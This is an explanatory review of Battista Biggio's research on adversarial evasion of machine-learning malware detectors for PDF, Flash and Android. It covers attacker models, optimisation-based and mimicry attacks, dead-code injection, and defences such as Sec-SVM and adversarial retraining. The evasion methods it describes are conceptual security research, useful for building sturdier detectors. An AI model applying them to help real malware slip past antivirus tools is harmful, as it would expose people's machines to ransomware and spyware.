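# Battista Biggio's work on adversarially robust malware detection

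## Learning-based malware detectors and Biggio's model of the attacker

Malware, such as viruses, ransomware and spyware, is software that harms the people whose machines it runs on. New samples appear faster than analysts can write rules for them, so antivirus companies increasingly rely on machine learning. A learning algorithm uses a large collection of files that people have labelled malicious or benign to find the characteristics that separate the two groups. The resulting detector can flag files that nobody has seen before. But malware writers can study the detector and alter their files until it no longer flags them. Researchers in adversarially robust malware detection measure how badly detectors fail against such attackers and look for ways to make the detectors fail less.

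Battista Biggio, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Cagliari in Italy, has worked on this problem since the early 2010s. According to his personal page, *Battista Biggio*, he received his doctorate from Cagliari in 2010, was a visiting researcher in Tübingen in 2011, and became a full professor at Cagliari in 2024. His co-authors on malware include Fabio Roli, Giorgio Giacinto, Davide Maiorca, Igino Corona, Ambra Demontis, Bojan Kolosnjaji and Luca Demetrio. In 2015 he co-founded Pluribus One, a cybersecurity company that grew out of the university, so he has a commercial as well as an academic stake in the field. Biggio and Roli (2017) list the company as their second affiliation in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, and Biggio's later papers on PDF and Windows malware do the same.

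### From a file to a verdict

Most of the detectors in this work use static analysis, which judges a file from its contents without running it. One example is Drebin, an Android detector that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) describe and attack in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* Drebin reads an app's compiled code and its manifest, the file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. It checks for a long list of items, such as particular permissions, system calls and network addresses. It then represents the app as a feature vector, a list of numbers with one position for each item, containing a 1 if the item is present and a 0 if it is absent.

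A classifier turns this vector into a score. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine (linear SVM), which computes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the feature vector, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant called the bias. The detector learns w and b during training. A positive weight counts towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign", and the detector flags the app if f(x) is zero or more.

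Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector has only three features: permission to send text messages (weight 1.5), a call that reads the phone's identity number (0.5), and a calendar component (−1.2). The bias is −1.0. A malicious app with the first two features and no calendar scores 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the detector flags it. If its author adds a calendar component, the score drops to −0.2 and the app passes.

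The threshold is zero by default, but it can be changed. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more malware through, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Researchers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. For a 1% rate, they set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of benign files, then measure the share of malware that scores above it. The false positive rate has to be low because benign files are so common. At 1%, a company that scans 10,000 clean files gets 100 false alarms.

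Many detectors look excellent by this measure. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) collected the published results of seven PDF malware detectors, five of which caught more than 99% of malicious files while wrongly flagging less than 0.1% of benign ones.

### Why a good test result misleads

Those figures come from ordinary tests, in which researchers collect files, train a detector on some of them and test it on the rest. Because both sets come from the same source, the results predict performance in use only if future files resemble the collected ones. Statisticians call this condition the stationarity assumption.

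Files change over time even without an attacker, but an attacker chooses the changes that hurt the detector most. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) raised the issue for intrusion detection and spam filtering. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) put the broken assumption at the centre of the problem, since anyone with some control over the training or test data can easily violate it. Collecting more test data would not help much, because an app like the malicious one with the calendar component does not exist until its author has a reason to build it.

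### Goal, knowledge and capability

If collected data cannot represent the attacker, the designer has to simulate one, which requires assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do. Barreno and colleagues had sorted attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates attacks that tamper with the training data from those that only exploit the trained classifier. Security violation separates attacks that get hostile input through from those that cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Specificity ranges from attacks that use one particular file to attacks that can use any file.

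In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli built a more detailed model on this taxonomy. Their attacker pursues a goal rationally, with a specified knowledge of the system and a specified capability to manipulate data. Once the designer has fixed the goal, knowledge and capability, the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem. Biggio's malware papers use this model with small variations.

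The attacker's goal in these papers is nearly always evasion, which means changing a malicious file so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. The changed file is called an adversarial example.

Biggio's model distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a perfect-knowledge attack, the attacker knows the features, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier, which for a linear SVM means every weight. Demontis and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, but include it as the worst case, an upper limit on how far detection can fall. In a limited-knowledge attack, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, but has neither the training data nor the weights. The attacker collects similar files elsewhere, trains a substitute called a surrogate classifier, develops the attack against it, and then tries the attack on the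 real detector. If the attacker can query the real detector, its verdicts can be used to label the surrogate's training data.

Many papers also describe zero-knowledge attacks, in which the attacker can only submit files and observe the response. Biggio and Roli think the name overstates the attacker's ignorance, because an attacker must know roughly what kind of features the detector uses to make changes to a file that have any effect. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that monitors how programs behave.

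The worst case is a true upper limit only if the attack finds the best possible change, and against non-linear classifiers the search can get stuck. Maiorca and colleagues point out that some classifiers have scores so noisy or so flat that an attacker does better by optimising against a smoother surrogate than against the classifier itself. A detector may therefore survive a perfect-knowledge attack only because the search was poor.

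Capability, the last part of the model, covers which features the attacker can change, in which direction, and how many of them.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

The general form of the problem comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they first presented at a conference in 2013 with an attack on PDF detectors. The attacker starts from a malicious file with feature vector x⁰ and looks for the vector x* that solves

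x* = arg min f(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The function f is the detector's score, or the surrogate's score if the attacker has limited knowledge. The distance d represents the effort needed to make the changes, and d_max is its upper limit. With binary features like Drebin's, d can be the number of features that differ.

For a linear classifier the solution is easy. The attacker goes through the features in order of absolute weight, largest first, and switches each one that would lower the score until the budget runs out. In the three-feature example, with a budget of one change, the attacker does best by deleting the text-message permission, which lowers the score from 1.0 to −0.5. For non-linear classifiers, Biggio and his co-authors use gradient descent. They compute the direction in which the score falls fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat, staying within the budget.

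The attacker pushes the score as low as possible, rather than just below zero, because the defender can stop a file that barely passes by moving the threshold a little. Biggio differs here from much of the work on images. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to adversarial examples by looking for the smallest change that makes a neural network mislabel a picture. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be minimal. Small changes are useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who can make larger changes to evade detection will make them.

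### Security evaluation curves

Any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, so Biggio repeats the attack with larger and larger budgets and plots the detection rate against them, which gives a security evaluation curve. The point at zero budget is the ordinary test result. The more slowly the curve falls from there, the more changes an attacker needs to evade detection.

In the 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters, using two kinds of linear classifier and four vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words. They trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the eight performed almost identically, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. The team then simulated a perfect-knowledge attacker who could insert or disguise a limited number of words in each spam message. Every filter failed completely somewhere between 30 and 50 changed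 words, but their performance declined at very different rates. A logistic regression classifier with 20,000 words performed best at every limit on changed words.

The curve depends on the attack used to produce it. A weak attack makes a detector look more robust than it is, and results for a budget measured in words don't predict results for a budget measured in bytes. Curves are therefore most useful for comparing detectors under the same attack, as in the spam test.

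### Why malware is harder to alter than an image

In the spam experiment, the team changed the emails' feature vectors without rewriting the emails. This shortcut is reasonable because almost any collection of words makes a valid message. It is similarly reasonable for images, since a picture with slightly altered pixels is still a picture.

In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) note that a single misplaced byte can break an executable file. They add that the distance limits researchers use to keep changes to images too faint to see may have no practical meaning for other kinds of data. The important requirement for malware is that the changed file still runs and does harm.

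This makes adding content generally safer than removing it. An app behaves as before if it gains a permission it doesn't need, but may stop working if it loses one. The best single change in the three-feature example, deleting the text-message permission, would ruin an app that makes its money by sending text messages. Many simulated attacks therefore allow only additions, by requiring in the optimisation problem that no feature value fall below its original value. However, Demontis and colleagues accept that injecting many features may not always be feasible, and that a detector could ignore added code if it analysed only the parts of the program that can run.

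The attacker must also turn the calculated feature vector into a working file, and there is no general formula for doing this. There may be no working file with the desired vector, or trying to build one may add features the attacker did not want. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduces the term "side-effect features" for these additions. On Android, for example, an attacker who hides a suspicious call may need extra code, which can also look suspicious.

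Readers therefore need to know whether an experiment used a feature-level attack or a working-file attack. In a feature-level attack, researchers change the numbers in the feature vector and never build the corresponding file. In a working-file attack, they produce a file that still runs and does harm. Maiorca and colleagues list eleven studies of evasion against PDF detectors from 2012 to 2019. Four of them, including Biggio's 2013 attack, built no files.

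Researchers disagree about how much this gap between feature vectors and real files matters. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) treats converting a vector back into a file as an obstacle for every attack that starts from features, and favours searching among real files from the start. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which side-effect features did not notably weaken attacks on a refined version of Drebin's feature set. Those experiments cover only one feature set, and a fairly convenient one, since many of its on/off features can be added independently. The gap is probably wider where features depend on each other.

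A feature-level result can be too pessimistic about a detector, because some of the simulated files could never exist. Similarly, in a test of a system that checks both faces and fingerprints, Biggio and colleagues simulated flawless fake fingerprints by copying genuine match scores, without making any fakes. The rate at which the system accepted impostors rose from 0.1% to about 70%, and they warned that the assumption of perfect fakes might be too pessimistic. A feature-level result can also be too optimistic, because limiting how many features an attacker can change does not account for every attack that uses working files. Some such attacks on PDF detectors exploit faults in the parser, the component that reads the file before its features are extracted.

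### Designing for the attacker in advance

Security work is often reactive. Attackers evade the detector, and the designer studies the new samples, retrains the detector, and waits for the next attack. Biggio argues for doing as much of this as possible before release. The designer should identify the most relevant threats, simulate the attacks, measure the damage, repair the detector if the damage is serious, and repeat. He and his co-authors call this proactive design, or security by design. They contrast it with security by obscurity, which depends on attackers never learning how the system works.

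According to the 2014 paper, proactive design does not end the arms race but should slow it, because each new attack takes more time and skill. But designers can only simulate attacks they have thought of, and finding a weakness is easier than repairing it. Biggio and colleagues described the design of secure classifiers as a separate, open problem. Sec-SVM, a variant of the linear SVM that caps the weight of every feature, was a later attempt to solve it for Android malware.

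## Experiments on file features: PDF and Flash detectors

Biggio and his colleagues measured how easily existing malware detectors fail before they tried to build a more secure one. They began in 2013 with PDF files, which Maiorca and colleagues describe in their PDF survey as the most dangerous carrier of malware from 2010 to 2014. This experiment and the group's later one on Flash files were both feature-level attacks. Other researchers then tested how much of the result holds for working files.

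### The 2013 attack on PDF detectors

A PDF is a collection of linked objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. Keywords in the file specify what each object is or does. For example, /OpenAction triggers an action when someone opens the document. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that count these keywords. The feature vector had about 100 entries, one for each keyword's count, capped at 100.

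The team allowed only additions, which are easy to make in a PDF because the format lets software save changes by appending new objects to the file. The budget d_max is the number of keywords added.

The team took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 benign files from the web. They trained on half the files, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. The attacks targeted linear SVMs, SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel (which allows curved boundaries between the classes), and small neural networks. The team set each detector to flag 0.5% of benign files, then measured how much malware it missed as the number of keywords the attacker could add rose from 0 to 50. In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker trained a surrogate classifier on only 100 files, labeled by the real detector.

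Attacks with perfect knowledge almost always evaded the linear SVMs after 5 to 10 keyword additions. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same for every file, so the attack keeps adding the most useful keyword until its count reaches the maximum. This keyword was usually /Linearized, which marks a PDF arranged for fast viewing on the web. The RBF SVMs took somewhat more additions to evade.

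Keeping the weights secret gave these detectors little protection. The surrogate attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge, and they worked about as well when the attacker used the files' true labels and never queried the detector.

The exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern. Each test set contained roughly 250 benign files, so a false positive rate of 0.5% corresponds to about one file.

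Earlier evasion algorithms had worked only on linear classifiers and on "convex-inducing" ones, where one of the two classes fills a region without dents or holes. PDF detectors had also faced cruder attacks. According to the PDF survey, Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou had lowered one detector's accuracy by more than 20% in 2012 by changing its six most informative features. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who also worked on the 2013 attack, had evaded decision trees by similar means but not an RBF SVM. This suggested that non-linear detectors might be safe, but the 2013 results contradicted it.

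In the survey, Maiorca and colleagues go further, claiming that the 2013 paper was the first to show that learning algorithms are vulnerable to optimisation-based evasion, before adversarial examples were discovered in deep networks. All three also worked on the 2013 paper. The claim is a little broad, since researchers had already studied how to evade linear classifiers with limited effort. It is easier to defend as a claim about gradient attacks on non-linear classifiers.

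### Why neural networks looked safe

At first the neural networks seemed much more robust than the SVMs. The explanation lies in how they produce their output. A network of this kind computes an internal score z and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The slope of the network's score g with respect to any feature contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when a malicious file scores 0.999, so adding any one keyword to that file barely changes its score. The attack algorithm stops when a step no longer lowers the score noticeably, so for many files it stopped almost where it started. Some changes would have evaded the network, but the slope was too small to guide the search to them.

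Biggio and colleagues solved this by adding a mimicry term to the attacker's objective, which pulls the file towards known benign ones:

minimise f(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n benign files xᵢ that the attacker has collected (in the experiment, at most the 50 nearest). Each contributes 1 if x matches it exactly, and less as the distance d grows. The constant h controls how quickly the contribution fades, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Where f is flat, this term still directs the search towards the benign files. As the file gets closer to them, the detector's own score also starts to fall.

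With this term, attackers evaded the neural networks far more often, whether their knowledge was perfect or limited. The term made attacks on linear SVMs less successful, because moving towards benign files used up additions that a direct attack would have used more effectively. Researchers now call the underlying problem gradient obfuscation.

### From feature vectors to working PDFs

Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack by raising keyword counts and did not build the corresponding PDFs. They considered that step straightforward, since an attacker can raise a count by adding a comment or a page. But adding an object often adds several keywords at once, whereas the simulation could raise each count separately. The experiment showed that the classifiers had exploitable weaknesses, but not that an attacker could exploit them with as few changes in a working harmful PDF.

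In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online detector that used 202 features and the votes of 1,000 decision trees. They knew 135 of the features and could change 68 by inserting dummy content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counted. Decision trees have no gradient to follow, so Šrndić and Laskov trained an SVM as a surrogate and attacked it with the 2013 method, including the mimicry term.

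They started from 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored as 100% malicious. After the attack, the median score fell to between 29% and 34%, depending on the surrogate's training data. Simply copying feature values from benign files did about as well, with medians from 28% to 42%. These were real files, so the weakness was not a product of the simulation. However, PDFrate searched the raw bytes without parsing the file properly, and Maiorca and colleagues point out that a better parser could easily counter this way of adding content.

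Šrndić and Laskov also found a case where tests on feature vectors were badly misleading. They repeated Smutz and Stavrou's attack, this time on the ten most informative features. The attack did slightly more damage on feature vectors than Smutz and Stavrou had reported, but it had almost no effect on real files, because Šrndić and Laskov could alter only five of the ten features, and altering each one also changed others.

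In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) modified PDF files directly instead of working with feature vectors. Their program randomly inserted, deleted and replaced objects in a malicious PDF, then ran each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to check that it still showed the original malicious network activity. It kept the most promising variants and repeated the process, using only the detector's scores as a guide. It found evasive versions of all 500 malicious PDFs in the study, both for a copy of PDFrate and for Hidost, a detector designed to resist evasion. This took one desktop computer about a week for PDFrate and two days for Hidost.

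Inserting page content in a single step was enough for 155 of the files to evade PDFrate. In one example, Xu and colleagues traced much of the effect to the number of fonts. Malware authors rarely include text, so PDFrate had learned to treat fonts as a sign of a benign file. Most of the files that evaded Hidost involved deletions as well as additions, so attackers can do more than add content, which was all the 2013 rule allowed.

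The perfect success rate against Hidost was partly due to a software error. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that Xu's program had computed some feature vectors wrongly. When they repeated the attack on the same version of Hidost with 100 test files, 84% of the files evaded it.

Maiorca and colleagues concluded from this history that nobody had a complete defence. They report that when several detectors were tested on 1,500 PDFs with malicious content embedded in benign documents, none reliably caught every type. They recommend a parser that follows the official PDF specification and extracts embedded files for separate analysis, and features that are hard for an attacker to change. They also recommend designing the learning algorithm with attacks in mind, for example by spreading its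 weights more evenly, which is the idea behind Sec-SVM.

### FlashBuster and the limits of retraining

The most obvious way to anticipate attacks is adversarial training, in which the designer simulates attacks, labels the results as malicious and retrains the detector. Šrndić and Laskov had found that a version of this worked when the designer anticipated the right attack, but that detection accuracy fell below 10% when the designer anticipated the wrong one.

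Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, tested adversarial training on Flash, a now-discontinued Adobe format for web animations and games. Their detector, FlashBuster, combined the kinds of information that earlier systems used. It had 14 structural features, which counted items such as frames, shapes, sounds and scripts, plus 4,724 features for the classes and methods of Flash's programming interface (API). For the experiments, they kept only the 50 features whose presence differed most between malicious and benign files, and capped each count at 10.

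The dataset contained 2,209 malicious and 4,426 benign files, half used for training and half for testing. Without an attack, the best classifier, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), detected more than 80% of malware at a 1% false positive rate and more than 98% at 2%.

The simulated attacker could only inject content. At a 5% false positive rate, every SVM missed all of the malware after 100 injections, while the random forest still caught 40%. The forest may have done better because it faced a weaker attack, which the team had developed against an SVM. The detection rates come from feature vectors, though the team also built a few working Flash files by hand to show that the vectors could be converted into files.

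For adversarial training, the team took 1,000 malicious training files, attacked each with 50, 100 and 150 changes, and added the resulting 3,000 vectors to the training data. New attacks defeated the retrained detectors almost as easily as before.

Maiorca and colleagues explain this failure by distinguishing two kinds of evasion. In blind-spot evasion, the changed file falls in a region of feature space with little or no training data, where the detector's verdict is more or less arbitrary. Retraining can correct this. In mimicry evasion, the changed file has the same feature values as benign files. Retraining cannot help because any rule that flags the malware will also flag those benign files, so the designer needs different features.

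The team expresses the distinction as a division of the error that an attack causes. Let f* be the best classifier for the original files and f′ the best classifier for the files after the attack. E is the error rate before the attack and E_a the error rate after it. Then

E_a(f*) − E(f*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f*) − E_a(f′)]

The first bracket is the feature vulnerability, the damage that remains even with the best possible retraining. The second is the learning vulnerability, which retraining can remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack raises the original classifier's error rate from 2% to 40%, and that the best retrained classifier would have an error rate of 15%. Of the 38 percentage points of error the attack adds, 13 are feature vulnerability and 25 are learning vulnerability.

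Nobody can compute the best possible classifier directly, so the team estimated feature vulnerability from the overlap between the benign files and the attack files. They used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 when two distributions are completely separate and 1 when they are identical. Half of this coefficient is an upper bound on the lowest achievable error rate. Their measure, m, is the increase in that bound caused by the attack:

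| Changes to each file | m, original detector | m, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

The attack files moved closer to the benign ones as the number of changes grew, and closer still when the attacker had to evade a retrained detector. So retraining closed some blind spots and pushed the attacker towards mimicking benign files.

The rise of 0.131 in the bound does not establish that mimicry was complete. Identical distributions would raise the bound to 0.5, and FlashBuster separated the original files well, so there is probably considerable room for a better classifier. The calculation is also rough because it treats both groups of files as bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in every direction.

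Adversarial training seemed to help with ordinary new malware. In a separate test, the team trained on malware from before 2016 and tested on 787 malicious files from 2016. The RBF SVM caught 69.5% of them, and 85.1% after adversarial training. But the test set contained no benign files, so some of the improvement may have come from the detector flagging more files of every kind.

### Features an attacker cannot change

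Maiorca and colleagues argued that FlashBuster was weak because it had no features that malware needs and benign files lack. If a detector has such features, an attacker cannot imitate benign files perfectly. Tong and colleagues looked for similar features in PDFs. They call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the malware. An example is the structural path to a script that runs when the document opens. They found eight conserved features among the 6,087 in the version of Hidost that Xu attacked, and seven among the 961 in a newer version.

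These features are not enough for a detector by themselves, because benign files can have them too. A classifier that used only the eight resisted every one of Xu's attacks, but missed 11% of ordinary malware at a 4% false positive rate. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and changed the simulated attacker, who could alter anything except the conserved features. They attacked the detector, added the successful vectors to the training data, retrained, and repeated the process. They then measured how many of 100 malicious PDFs failed to evade the detector under Xu's working-file attack:

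| Attack used for retraining | Older Hidost | Newer Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Feature-level, all features changeable | 62% | 70% |
| Feature-level, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Xu's working-file attack | 96% | 98% |

Retraining can therefore work much better than the Flash experiment suggests. One likely reason is that the Flash team added only a single batch of attack samples. When Tong and colleagues retrained the older Hidost on Xu's attack, they needed ten rounds, and the first few had little effect.

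Retraining on Xu's attack gave the best result for the older Hidost, but most detectors retrained this way caught nothing when tested against MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose which features to add. Detectors retrained with the conserved features fixed caught everything in the same test. Some attacks still bypassed the conserved features by placing scripts at paths that Hidost did not check, so the method depends on the detector checking the relevant parts of the file.

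It is also hard to guess which features are conserved. Xu and colleagues found that the PDF reader they tested ran scripts without the /JavaScript keyword, even though the keyword looks essential to malware that relies on JavaScript. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features related to JavaScript, the newer Hidost resisted 53% of attacks, compared with 100% when they fixed the full set.

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to guarantee robustness instead of testing it against particular attacks. They defined limits on the attacker, such as allowing any insertion but only within one main branch of the PDF's object tree. They then calculated bounds on a neural network's output for all the files possible within each limit. If a file is still classified as malicious at the worst bound, no attack within that limit can succeed.

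They also tested monotonic classifiers, in which adding a feature can never make a file look more benign. One provably caught 99% of the test malware whatever the attacker inserted. This is strong evidence that, at least with Hidost's features, attackers cannot make malicious PDFs fully mimic benign ones by only adding features, since the malicious PDFs must have contained something that most benign ones lacked. Maiorca and colleagues did not try a monotonic classifier on Flash.

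The guarantee comes with more false positives. The monotonic classifier wrongly flagged 1.78% of benign files, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network in the study. It also failed completely when attackers moved the malicious code elsewhere in the document, which counts as a deletion plus an addition. Chen and colleagues trained another network to resist limited deletions as well as insertions. It still caught 44% of the malware after three weeks of attacks designed for it, with a false positive rate of 1.89%.

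Their study also compared attacks on feature vectors with attacks on real files. The detectors caught on average 0.62% of the feature vectors altered by a gradient attack that could add and delete features without limit. When the team built the corresponding PDFs, the attack failed on 94.25% of them, often because the changes had broken the file. This figure cannot be applied directly to the 2013 attack, which allowed only additions and should have broken fewer files.

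Most of these PDF experiments drew on the same Contagio collection. Xu and colleagues selected 500 malicious files, which the teams of Tong and Chen reused. These files exploit two flaws in Adobe's PDF reader catalogued in 2007 and 2009. According to the PDF survey, attackers had largely moved to Office documents by 2019. The detection rates may therefore poorly predict how the same detectors would handle newer malware.

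## A theory and a controlled test: making an Android detector more secure

The PDF and Flash studies pointed to better features and better retraining. Demontis and colleagues instead changed how a detector learns its weights. They worked on Drebin, a detector light enough to run on a phone, which Daniel Arp, Konrad Rieck and others had published in 2014. Arp and Rieck joined the Cagliari team for the study.

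Drebin's features fall into eight groups, four from the manifest and four from the code. The team's data contained more than a million features, but the linear SVM typically gives a non-zero weight to only a small fraction of them. An attacker who finds the features with the heaviest weights can get malware classified as benign with a few changes.

### The bound on what one change can do

Drebin's features are all 0 or 1, so changing feature k moves the score by exactly |w_k|. An attacker who changes K features can therefore lower the score by no more than the sum of the K largest absolute weights. Dividing by K gives the loss per change:

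(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ max |w_j|

Here x is the original app, x′ is the altered one, and the bracketed subscripts rank the weights from largest to smallest. The average of the K largest weights cannot exceed the largest, which gives the second inequality. So a designer who wants each change to matter less should reduce the largest weight.

Averaged over the study's runs, the largest weight was about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for an average of many SVMs, and 0.5 for the team's Sec-SVM. If a malicious app scored 5 on each detector, an attacker would need at least 2 changes to bring the score down to 0 against the SVM, 5 against the averaged SVMs, and 10 against Sec-SVM.

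Shrinking the weights doesn't make a detector harder to evade if its scores shrink in proportion. Halving every weight and the bias, for example, halves the largest weight but also halves the scores, so the detector is exactly as easy to evade. Its security depends on how evenly it spreads its weights across features. Demontis and colleagues account for this in their theory by fixing the sum of the absolute weights at 1. The greatest possible loss per change is then 1 when a single feature carries all the weight, and 1/d when all d features share it equally.

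### Sec-SVM

Sec-SVM finds its weights by solving

minimise ½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), subject to w_k^lb ≤ w_k ≤ w_k^ub for every feature k

The label yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app. The first term discourages large weights. The second penalizes each training app that does not fall on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. This penalty also stops the scores from shrinking towards zero. The constant C balances the two terms. So far, this is the standard linear SVM. The only new part is the "box constraint" at the end, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit.

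The training algorithm improves the weights in small steps and moves any weight that goes outside its limits back to the nearest limit. The problem stays convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The finished detector is as fast as Drebin.

Earlier researchers had tried to even out the weights using rules of thumb. Demontis and colleagues connect their version to a theorem that Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor published in 2009, which shows that training an SVM with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to training one without the penalty while an opponent corrupts the data in the worst possible way. The form of the penalty depends on the opponent. The usual penalty, on the squared weights, corresponds to an opponent who alters every feature slightly. Malware writers prefer to change a few features completely. If the total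 amount of change is fixed, such an opponent does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the matching penalty is on that weight. The box constraint has essentially the same effect as this penalty.

Evenly distributed weights make the detector more complex. As the limits tighten, more weights end up exactly at a limit, and the detector relies on a great many features, some of them redundant. A sparse detector, with few non-zero weights, is more compact, but an attacker has fewer features to manipulate. Even weights probably also make explanations less useful, because Drebin shows users which features contributed most to a verdict, and that list is not very informative when thousands of features contribute about equally.

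### The test

The team used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, the team trained the detectors on 30,000 randomly chosen apps, gave the simulated attacker another 30,000 to train a surrogate classifier, and tested on the rest. They kept the 10,000 features whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps.

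They chose Sec-SVM's weight limits by trying several values and scoring each mainly on ordinary detection and, to a small degree, on detection under simulated attack. The chosen limits were looser for positive weights than for negative ones, so signs that an app was malicious could count for more than signs that it was benign.

In the main attacks, which were feature-level, the attacker could add any feature. In a stronger version, the attacker could also remove features found in the code, but not those in the manifest. Under the perfect-knowledge attack, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell to 60% after two changes for the SVM and after fifteen for Sec-SVM. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, though its figures give 7.5.

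The attacks also showed which features the SVM relied on. The feature that attackers most often changed was a system call for reading the text of an SMS. Only 2.4% of the malware contained this call, and the SVM treated it as a strong sign of a benign app, so the attack added it to about 90% of the malicious apps, averaged over budgets. Against Sec-SVM, the attack almost never added the call and mostly removed features that were common in malware.

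Without an attack, the averaged SVMs did best, catching more than 96% of malware at the 1% setting. The SVM and Sec-SVM did slightly worse. A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which attackers could not remove, did much worse.

The team also ran about 1,500 malicious apps through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles code to protect it from copying. Seven combinations of its techniques produced about 10,500 altered apps. Every detector's detection rate stayed at or above 90%. This offers limited reassurance, because DexGuard was not designed to evade the detectors and left the manifest mostly intact, and some of the original malware was also in the collection used for training.

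Mimicry was less efficient per change than the perfect-knowledge attack, because the attacker only knew which features were common in benign apps. But after enough changes, the malware had almost the same feature vectors as benign apps. This is the feature vulnerability that Maiorca and colleagues measured for Flash, and no choice of weights can remove it. Demontis and colleagues thought it would be very difficult for attackers to make that many changes to an app and keep it working.

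### Can retraining keep attackers ignorant?

Demontis and colleagues don't try to counter malware that encrypts all its code or downloads it later, which defeats any static analysis. They argue that these techniques leave traces, and that apps with such traces should be sent to a system that runs them. They also concede that Sec-SVM's results may be unsatisfying when the attacker has perfect or limited knowledge. They propose retraining often and varying the training data so that attackers never learn enough about the current detector.

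That answer seems to conflict with Biggio's own objection to security by obscurity, and there is little evidence for it. In the 2013 PDF experiment, surrogates trained on 100 files were nearly as useful to attackers as the real weights. In the Android test, the surrogate and the detector were trained on different apps, and the team still listed limited-knowledge attacks as a weakness. If fresh data resembles the old data, it will produce similar weights. Data that attackers could not obtain might help more, but the experiment did not test this, because both sets of apps came from the same collection.

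Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested regular retraining on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it every month with labels for the 400 apps it was least sure about. The attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. Attackers with perfect knowledge had an average success rate of 100% against Drebin and Sec-SVM over 30 months. Such attackers see each new detector, so this result cannot show whether secrecy helps. But the study also included an attacker who knew nothing about the features, and so had no knowledge that retraining could make out of date. This attacker inserted random pieces until the verdict changed, and succeeded 62% of the time on average across the detectors that lacked a built-in guarantee against additions.

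Retraining can also help by letting the detector learn from the attacks themselves. When Herzog and colleagues included altered malware in the monthly updates, the perfect-knowledge attack still evaded Sec-SVM in 86% to 90% of cases, but its success against one neural network fell from 100% to between 21% and 26%. *REPLICANT* (2026) combines regular retraining with adversarial training, and reports that the combination keeps up with changing apps as well as regular retraining does and resists attacks as well as adversarial training does.

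Herzog's team took the inserted code from an existing bank and added its known effects to the feature vectors without rebuilding the apps. A hundred insertions is also a lot, so the results are more a stress test than an estimate of what happens to phones.

### Working apps against Sec-SVM

Sec-SVM's security depends on changes being difficult for an attacker to make. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* tested this with an attack that produces working apps. The attack transplants code from benign apps into malware, behind conditions that are never true when the app runs, though static analysis cannot easily determine this. The new code never executes, so the malicious behaviour should stay the same. The researchers also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which would reveal severe damage but not every fault.

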